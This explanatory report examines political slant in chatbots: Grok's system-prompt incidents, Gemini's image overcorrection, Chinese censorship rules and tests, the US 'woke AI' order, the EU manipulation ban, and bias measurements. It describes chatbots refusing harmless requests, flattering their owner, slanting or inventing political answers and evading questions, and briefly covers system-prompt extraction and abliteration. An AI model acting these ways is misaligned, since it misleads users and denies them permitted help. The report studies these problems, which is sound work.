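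SpaceDaily reported that one user got a reply from Grok saying its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. Chatbots can produce false explanations like this, so the reply was weak evidence until xAI confirmed the change. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said someone had got around its review process for prompts but did not name the person. It promised to tighten its reviews, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

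On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. An update at about 11 p.m. the night before had restored instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed, and blamed three lines. The first described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, the second required it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third required it to reply like a human and be engaging. When the posts in a thread were hateful, Grok's replies were hateful too.

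The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people, which xAI's explanation cited, did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. Outsiders had been blaming a different instruction, which xAI had added over the July 4 weekend and which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) links the posts to that change, which had also been Willison's best guess. If xAI's explanation is right, people who relied on the published prompts suspected the wrong line. They also could not check the explanation, because repeating the ablations would require the complete instructions.

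The instructions can't be the whole cause of Grok's behavior. Willison (2026), in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quotes the programmer Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the prompt does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. With better post-training, Grok probably would not have behaved this way when given the same three lines of instructions.

Grok 4, which xAI released the same week, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about Israel and the Palestinians concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. When he asked for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported, it searched for Musk's posts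 and answered "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt, which contained an instruction to look for sources representing all parties. He guessed that Grok used Musk's opinions as a guide because it could identify him as the owner of xAI, the company that built it. xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15 and added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A chatbot can therefore favour its owner's views without being instructed to, and an outsider who saw only its answers could easily conclude that it had been.

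The cause of the November episode is less clear. Grok claimed Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning users had worded their questions to produce such answers, and xAI deleted posts, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

### An overcorrection at Google

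Google had a comparable failure in February 2024, about three weeks after it gave its chatbot Gemini a new image generator. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and only began to restore the feature, for paying customers, in late August. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also come to refuse some harmless requests, which Google had not intended.

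Google meant to counter a known bias in image generators, which tend to show doctors as white men, for example, but nobody seems to have wanted the historical errors. Like the Grok posts, these errors were obvious to anyone who saw them. A slight overcorrection in written answers about a topic such as immigration might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Chatbots sold for their politics

Some companies advertise a viewpoint. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, launched a chatbot called Arya in 2024. Users soon got it to repeat its system prompt, in which Gab told it to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged. The same prompt described Arya as unbiased and impartial. People who choose a right-wing chatbot know roughly what views to expect, but they would not learn from that description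 that Gab had written the opinions in advance.

Grok has moved closer to this kind of product. When xAI released a test version of Grok 4.20 early in 2026, a spokesperson called it "the only non-woke AI in existence" (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, Fox News). Musk shared screenshots in which chatbots were asked to answer yes or no. Grok answered "no" when asked whether Trump is racist, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini declined to choose. In another comparison shared online, Grok answered "yes" and ChatGPT "no" when asked whether Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran. The screenshots show that xAI treats firm answers on contested questions as a selling point, but people picked them to make a point, so they don't show how often the chatbots differ.

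### How far a system prompt can move answers

Musk also publicly promised to fix an answer by morning after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. The answer became "low fertility rates", one of Musk's own causes, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper tested the effect of xAI's prompts by asking Grok 41 political questions under the successive prompts xAI had used. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July 6 prompt, which invited politically incorrect claims, it answered that data linked the left to more violent incidents. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the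 right, especially on government and the economy.

However, about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). That works out to more than 20 answers moving right and about 14 moving left. So xAI could change Grok's answers within days, but it had much less control over the direction of each change.

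xAI also sells businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. On the same questions, that version gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The comparison is good evidence that the system prompt caused much of the slant, because it keeps the underlying model largely the same. The test cannot recover exactly what users saw in May, though, if xAI had since changed the model as well.

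In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with their own system prompts. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, such as whether the state should stop subsidising art. In the system prompt, they told each model to answer from a left-wing position and then from a right-wing one, and compared how often it answered yes. Most models' answers barely changed, including those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The answers of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Google's small Gemma 2 changed markedly. Adding detailed positions on nine issues, from gun control to vaccine mandates, made little difference.

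The researchers then left the system prompt alone and put four political questions in the user's message, each with the answer a left-winger or a right-winger would give. This shifted answers much more, mainly on economic questions, and the shift grew as they raised the number of examples from one to nine.

A further check casts doubt on some of those shifts. The researchers reversed the questions so that "yes" meant less freedom. A model that had adopted an ideology should have reversed its answers too, but most models' answers shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected. The models were probably reacting to the form of the questions as well as to the politics. When Bianchi and colleagues mixed both kinds of question and tested six languages, the GPT-5 models still followed the examples in every language, while the answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed in English.

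These results don't show that system prompts are safe. Many of the models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and a one-word answer can't show a change of emphasis. A model might answer "no" to ending art subsidies under both prompts, yet write a paragraph about wasted taxes under one and about struggling theatres under the other. xAI's prompts also gave Grok practical instructions, such as to distrust the media, which may affect a written answer more than the label "right-wing".

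Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, found much larger effects when they asked seven open models to take on invented personas. They used a standard 62-statement political questionnaire and added explicit ideological cues to the personas. Right-wing authoritarian cues moved all seven models in the intended direction. Left-wing libertarian cues moved three of the four smallest models the wrong way on economics, but worked as intended on all the models with 70 billion parameters or more. Whether an instruction works therefore depends on its wording, the model and how researchers measure the answer. None of these experiments measured users' beliefs, but a separate field experiment with a hidden instruction did.

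### How a change in post-training differs

Changing a model in post-training takes more work than editing its prompt. xAI switched Grok's prompt back and forth several times in about ten days in July 2025, which would be hard to do by retraining.

A slant from post-training is also harder to trace, because the prompt contains no instruction for a user to extract. If xAI had trained the slant into Grok, the business version would have had it too, and the *Times* would have had no neutral version for comparison. Researchers would have needed an older copy of the model, and companies often withdraw older models.

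Post-training also determines how readily a model obeys a political instruction, which may be why similar prompts shifted GPT-5 mini's answers but barely changed GPT-4.1's. A company could therefore train a chatbot to be easier for its operators to steer without giving it a slant of its own.

### What companies publish

Anthropic publishes the most about how it wants a chatbot to handle contested questions. On its own platforms, it wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, use neutral terms, and describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and conduct the company wants from the model, makes balance on controversial topics a default that operators can turn off, for example to get one-sided arguments for debate practice. An operator may also have Claude keep its system prompt confidential,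 but Claude should not deny that the prompt exists. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training to create example text and rank answers.

In the Model Spec, its public rules for model behaviour, OpenAI asks ChatGPT to "assume an objective point of view". But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading models as of November 2025, while OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, calls Anthropic the only major lab to publish its system prompts and does not mention xAI's.

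Published prompts let outsiders date a change and guess at its motive. In September 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compared two versions of the prompt and found a long new rule against quoting lyrics. The rule appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Readers can also see what a company tells its chatbot about the company itself. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for almost three weeks. Its prompt for Claude Opus 5 told the model to confirm the suspension, give a fair account without opinions, and refer users to Anthropic's statement.

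However, the published text is incomplete. Willison found that Anthropic left out the instructions for web search, memory and other features, and published no prompts for its products Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The search instructions matter for political questions because they can affect which sources Claude uses. Businesses that build on a model may not see all of its instructions either. Willison noticed that GPT-5 could give the correct date when he hadn't supplied it, which suggested that OpenAI was adding its own hidden prompt before the developer's.

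Even a complete prompt would not explain every answer. In March 2026, Claude was already declining to say yes or no about Trump, but the passage allowing it to decline one-word answers on contested questions was new in the prompt Anthropic published the following month. Either post-training had already produced the behaviour, or the earlier prompt encouraged it less directly. Principles also leave room for interpretation. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* quotes a critique of the constitution that raises the question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers who examine the company critically.

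Outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. They can ask the chatbot in several different ways to repeat its instructions and check whether the text stays the same, as Willison did with ChatGPT's study mode, but this method is unreliable. When Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, seemed to refuse such a request, Willison first reported it as secrecy, then found that it might have been a display fault. Some governments now legally require disclosure, but a company that posts its prompts voluntarily can leave out a line without breaking any rule.

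### Would anyone notice a subtler change?

Users caught the worst of the Grok episodes within hours, but those interventions were crude, and people might not notice subtler ones.

But a more careful intervention would be harder to notice. The "white genocide" replies stood out because they answered questions about baseball. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, and had asked for slightly more coverage of attacks on white farmers, few users would have noticed. Grok also replies in public, where thousands of people can compare its posts. Most chatbots answer in private, so a user who gets a slanted answer has nothing to compare it with.

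Outsiders have detected some less obvious changes. Fortune (2025) reported that users noticed Grok's shift to the right in July 2025 and that an outside programmer traced it to the new prompt. This was possible because xAI had posted the prompt and Musk had talked about what he wanted to change. If a company did neither, outsiders would have only the chatbot's answers to examine.

An auditor who can see only a chatbot's answers needs many of them to detect a small change. If a hidden instruction raises the share of answers on a subject that favour the government from 50% to 52%, the auditor would need about 5,000 independent answers from before the change and 5,000 from after it for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Even then, the auditor would miss the change about half the time because of random variation. About 200 answers from each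 period would be enough to detect a rise to 60% equally often. The auditor must also have begun collecting answers before the change, and would still have to rule out an ordinary model update as the cause.

Changes at AI companies can go unreported for months. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's models write, stopped reviewing edits in April 2026 without announcing it. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reported this in August. The halt was not an attempt to slant the site. A small change to a private chatbot's answers would be harder to find, because anyone could read Grokipedia.

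We also can't tell from the known incidents how many others there were. A record of ten incidents could mean that companies made ten hidden changes and the public caught all of them, or that they made 1,000 and the public caught 1%. The number of incidents at each company doesn't show which one interferes most, either. Grok accounts for most of the known cases partly because it posts in public, xAI publishes many of its prompts, and its owner announces some of the changes he wants.

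## Government rules on what a model may say

A company can drop its own rules for a chatbot at any time, but it has to obey the law where it operates. China's government requires chatbots to follow official values and has a standard for testing whether they do. The United States sets conditions on the models that federal agencies buy. The European Union bans some manipulative AI but doesn't regulate political slant itself.

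### What China requires

China's main regulation on chatbots, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires chatbots to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", twelve official ideals that include patriotism, harmony and democracy. It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. The ban on harming the nation's image is so broad that it could cover an accurate account of a famine or a massacre.

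The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or an organisation's internal tools. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model to correct the problem and report it. Regulators can suspend a service whose provider refuses to comply and block foreign chatbots that break the rules.

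The national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, explains how to test a model, which the measures do not. The current version took effect on November 1, 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration process, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

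The standard lists 31 risks, eight of which concern socialist values. This table shows the stage at which its main duties apply.

| Stage | Duty | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Reject any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Check at least 10% of the screening records |
| Filtering training data | Remove such content from what remains | At least 96% of 4,000 or more items must pass a human check |
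| Post-training | Train the people who label examples, and have a second person approve each safety example | Check the records |
| Model's answers | At least 90% must be free of the listed risks | Ask at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more |
| Refusals | Refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and at most 5% of permitted ones | Ask at least 300 questions of each kind |
| Running the service | Screen users' messages and suspend repeat offenders | Check the system and interview its monitors |

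The 90% test applies to text that comes directly from the model, so a company can't pass by putting a filter in front of a model that gives forbidden answers. It has to train the model to give acceptable answers, and anyone who downloads the model gets the effects of that training too.

A chatbot that avoided Chinese politics altogether would also fail, because the permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, and the model may refuse at most one in 20 of them. Probably the safest way to pass is to answer as the government would. The standard also defines accuracy partly as agreement with "mainstream perception", which is a doubtful guide to the truth in a country where the state controls the press.

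The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that regulators can enforce the strictest parts of the rules, because Chinese companies release models so quickly. But *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes a 2025 campaign by China's internet regulator, which reported that the company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive content.

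### What Chinese models refuse, omit and invent

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, who wrote that paper, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from censored events on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They put the questions to most of the models in 100 separate conversations.

In Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But Baichuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at about 8%, so the evidence that Chinese models refuse more often is stronger than the evidence that they answer inaccurately more often.

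Some of the inaccurate answers were bizarre. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Other inaccurate answers were evasive. When a model was asked about internet censorship, it left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and praised the government for creating a "clean space".

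Pan and Xu considered whether something other than regulation could explain the results. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply less capable. All the models refused less in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models remained larger than the gap between languages. If Chinese training text were the whole explanation, asking in English should have removed most of the difference. This second check is weaker, because a Chinese company's model may have learned from more Chinese text overall, which can affect its English answers too.

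ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the study released before the interim measures took effect, and it refused least. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's origins at a university might also explain the difference, and a single model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu say they have not shown that regulation was the cause.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests a related possibility, that Chinese models are simply more cautious about everything. It compares refusals of harmful political requests with refusals of equally harmful requests that aren't political. The calculation is:

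(Chinese political rate − Chinese non-political rate) − (US political rate − US non-political rate)

If Chinese models were equally cautious about both kinds, the result would be about zero. It was positive, so the extra refusals were concentrated in politics. But the comparison had only four models from each country. Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even the most extreme result would arise by chance one time in 70.

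Russian models show a similar pattern. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), GigaChat and YandexGPT refused a very high share of questions about political figures when asked in Russian. Some apparent refusals in that test were failures to recognise the person.

### From refusing to repeating the official line

Newer Chinese models tend to answer political questions. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still often refused political questions, but the other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions. They could also be critical of China. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and described the violations as extensively documented.

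Chinese models generally became less favourable to China when Ozerov added a system prompt saying that a company in the United States was using them. Running them as coding agents seemed to have the same effect. A test without such context may therefore overstate the slant that an American business would see.

The shift from refusals to endorsements also appears in models that handle pictures. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) compares four generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Framing that matched the state's position rose about fivefold according to one LLM judge and sevenfold according to another. Refusals fell for three generations and then rose again, so an auditor who counted only refusals could have concluded during the decline that Qwen was becoming more open. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the explicit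 refusals but less than 5% of the state-aligned answers.

The standard would encourage this, since it penalises both forbidden answers and unnecessary refusals. But the earlier Qwen generations came out before it took effect, and companies have commercial reasons to make their models answer more questions.

Some benchmarks give models credit for censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models go along with propaganda claims, so a model that refuses anything political scores well. To check for this, the researchers added 50 accurate claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like other political claims, but part of the apparent caution of two Chinese companies' models turned out to be political censorship.

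### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese models. NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

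The rates behind that ratio are low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed the narratives CAISI looked for at a rate of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

In a later test, CAISI found that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Its published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 in July 2026 focus on capabilities and security and include no censorship score.

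CAISI is part of the US government, which treats China as a rival, and CAISI itself chose which narratives to count as misleading. But Pan and Xu's results support CAISI's findings, as does a test by the German company Aleph Alpha. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers on only 17% to 41% of 967 sensitive topics. Aleph Alpha sells competing models. Pan and Xu disclose that they own shares in American technology companies but say this did not influence their study.

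Studies differ on whether the language of a prompt affects the answer. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese from more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots. This may be because it tested finished chatbots, whose filters and hidden instructions may work in every language. Pan and Xu reached the models through programming interfaces, where some of those controls may be missing.

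### Separating the filter from the model

Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that training produced and run the model on their own computer, without the company's app, system prompt or output filter. If a model answers freely on a private computer but not in the app, one of those controls must be the cause. If it still refuses or repeats the official position, it learned to do so in training.

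Users can sometimes see filters at work. In November 2026, AIthropology Lab asked nine models about feminism in China for *The answers that disappear* (2026), and twice saw text appear on the screen and then vanish. In one case, DeepSeek was asked in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. It found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them before the text vanished. A model can't erase what it has written, so something else in the service must have removed the text. Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot delete the whole conversation.

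But much of the behaviour remains in the weights. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that an open Qwen model, running without a company filter, refused 23 of the 27 times it was asked about the events of 1989, including all nine times in English.

The results for DeepSeek's R1 model are less clear. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares its answers to 100 questions on China with those of other, mostly Western, models. DeepSeek's own version differed from the others in every category, while a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. On American politics, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. This suggests DeepSeek's service added much of the difference, but Amazon may have used different settings or instructions. The score also measures only how unusual an answer is, so it would miss any slant the comparison models share.

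A model trained to refuse a question may still have the information to answer it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) finds that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese. The paper argues that models readily recognise sensitive subjects and that training determines how they respond. The Chinese models refused to discuss Tiananmen however mild the question was, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as requests became more extreme, as one would expect of a safety rule.

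### Trying to remove the viewpoint

Anyone with the weights can also retrain or edit them. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the volunteer-run site anoni.net, describes attempts by two companies in October 2026. Interpretic AI edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B and tested it on 113 of Pan and Xu's more sensitive questions. An LLM judge classed 98 of the original model's answers as censored, compared with four of the edited model's. Hirundo trained another Qwen model further to make it forget certain behaviour, and reported that censored, biased or propagandistic answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0%.

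Both companies measured their own products, and anoni.net found no independent replication. Interpretic AI did not name its judge or say whether people checked its verdicts. It also warned that an answer with real content isn't necessarily correct.

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* shows why that warning matters. The study used a version of Qwen altered by abliteration, which finds and removes the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. The edited model's answers described what happened in 1989, but those in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, also included the government's name for the events, a "political disturbance". The model also kept a slant on Taiwan that depended on the script of the question.

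Ozerov similarly found that retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China but could still show the original slant. Refusals are probably easier to remove than a political slant because they resemble each other, while a slant is expressed in different words on different subjects. Part of the slant may also come from state text in the pretraining data, which affects Western models too. An "uncensored" Chinese model may therefore answer far more questions but still give slanted answers.

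### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. The order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully, putting historical accuracy, science and objectivity first, and admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). This principle includes the ban on intentional, hidden partisan judgments described earlier. One of the order's examples is Google's image generator changing the race of historical figures, though the order doesn't name the company.

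The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance in December 2025. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and must write the two principles into contracts for language models. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model and its acceptable uses, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. Unlike the Chinese standard, the guidance includes no bank of political questions and no pass mark. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

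The same month, Trump signed another order that told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws requiring models to alter truthful answers. The order extended the argument about truthfulness beyond federal purchasing, but it was aimed at the states, not at what companies train their models to say.

### Guarding neutrality or defining it

Supporters can argue that the government is acting as a customer. A civil servant who asks a chatbot to summarise research on crime should not get a summary that the chatbot's developer has quietly adjusted to suit one party. The neutrality principle would forbid both conservative and progressive dogma. It covers only judgments that developers build in intentionally, so a vendor isn't at fault for slants its model picked up from the web. A company can comply by disclosing a viewpoint, and it can still sell a partisan chatbot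 to other customers.

The objection is that the order itself takes a side. It gives DEI as its only example of a dogma, and its description of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. People use these ideas politically, but researchers also study them and disagree about the evidence. If a model's answer cites some experiments that found racial discrimination in hiring, one official might call it truth-seeking and another might call it dogma. A vendor that could lose a contract therefore has a reason to limit the model's answers on the subject, even if nobody tells it to. Companies often sell agencies and the public much the same model, so the change could also affect many users outside government.

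Enforcement would show which description is better. Grok would be a good test, because xAI has sold it to federal agencies and its owner has openly pushed its answers to the right. If officials acted only against left-leaning models, the neutral wording would offer little protection. The text leaves vendors a great deal of freedom, and the main danger is that it is vague.

It is hard to tell whether the order has changed any models' answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the months after it, but the timing doesn't show that the order prompted them. New models also appear so often that simply comparing answers from before and after July 2025 would mix the order's effect with those of many other changes.

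### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

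An ordinary slanted answer would rarely meet all of these conditions. A chatbot that praises China's political system without mentioning that opposition parties are banned may give a student a false impression, but any harmful decision that resulted would be hard to identify. A chatbot that secretly used deceptive techniques to talk patients out of necessary treatment would be much more likely to meet them. The rule is therefore poorly suited to preventing small shifts in opinion across millions of people, even if their combined political effect is large.

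### How the three regimes compare

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Services for the public in mainland China | Models that federal agencies buy | AI systems sold or used in the EU |
| Demand | Official values and a ban on listed content | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | No harmful manipulation |
| Penalty | Suspension, other penalties or prosecution | Loss of the contract and removal costs | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
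| Disclosure | Rules are public, but test questions need not be | Vendors give documents to agencies | No specific duty to disclose political slant |

China's rules are the most coercive, because a company can't legally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without accepting them. An American company can turn down federal contracts and still offer its chatbot to the public. The EU can impose very large fines, but not for taking the wrong side in a political argument.

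China's rules also have effects abroad. They don't apply to someone in Ohio who runs Qwen on a laptop, but that person still gets a model whose maker had to satisfy Chinese regulators. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that people have downloaded Qwen models more than three billion times and that American companies use them. One developer can download a model repeatedly, so the number is only a rough indication of the rules' reach.

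As written, the Chinese standard is more specific than the American guidance. It even requires the keyword list to have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. This specificity helps researchers predict how models will behave, but it doesn't help users whose answers disappear, because the standard doesn't require companies to say which rule they applied.

### What is known about users' beliefs

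These tests all scored models' answers and did not measure whether users changed their minds. No study cited here tracked what people came to believe after using a model under the Chinese, American or European rules.

Pan and Xu suggest that the effect of a refusal depends on what the user already knows. People who know about Liu Xiaobo may ask about him to test the chatbot, and they learn little from a refusal. Someone who has never heard of him loses the chance to learn about him, and may not realise it. In one of their examples, DeepSeek wouldn't give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A tourist would be unlikely to recognise that refusal as political censorship.

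The move from refusals to official answers could make persuasion more likely, because a refusal at least gives users a hint that something is missing, while a fluent answer does not. Researchers could test this with open models by randomly giving people either the original Qwen or an edited version, letting them ask about the same events, and surveying them some weeks later. The effect would be harder to isolate inside China, because people there also hear the official account at school and in the news.

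## Measuring political slant in widely used chatbots

Few laws outside China require chatbots to favour a political side, but many users suspect chatbots of leaning left or right. Any such slant matters more as people turn to chatbots during elections. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, cites polls in which 8% to 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the pollsters asked.

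Chatbots usually score left of centre on political questionnaires, while companies report little bias in their own tests. Chatbots also adapt their answers to the person asking, which most tests cannot detect.

### Questionnaires with fixed answers

The simplest method is to give a model a political questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass, for example, has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A formula turns the answers into two scores, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian).

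Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave this questionnaire to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions. In all three model families, the larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers. The 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse model's position on the chart varied by language, while the 32-billion-parameter version was in the left-libertarian corner in nearly all of them. Turkish, Polish, Slovenian and Persian answers often departed from the trend. English answers were among the most left-libertarian.

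It is unclear how well these scores reflect ordinary use. Few people would disagree with the test's statement that globalisation should serve humanity before multinational companies, and the test has no neutral option for a model that would otherwise set out both sides. Users also rarely ask a chatbot to pick one of four numbered answers. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues (2024) compared this format with free answers. The free answers were more right-wing and libertarian, while fixed choices often produced neutral answers or refusals.

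Missing answers can distort the scores too. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer 29.3% of the time in Russian but 0.5% in English, so its scores in the two languages are based on different sets of statements.

### Ratings by readers

Another method is to show people chatbots' answers and ask which way the answers lean politically. Westwood and colleagues did this in 2025 with answers on contentious topics. Harrison (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant, and that more users trusted the answers when the models were prompted to be neutral.

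The Democrats' ratings are more informative because partisans tend to see their own side's views as common sense. But readers won't notice that an answer leaves out a relevant fact unless they already know it, and they may see an accurate answer as slanted if the facts suit one party.

### What the companies count

OpenAI built its October 2025 test from 100 topics, with five questions on each, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For the US border, the neutral question is what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version combines a claim that the country is being invaded with a question about why it doesn't use the military.

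GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones.

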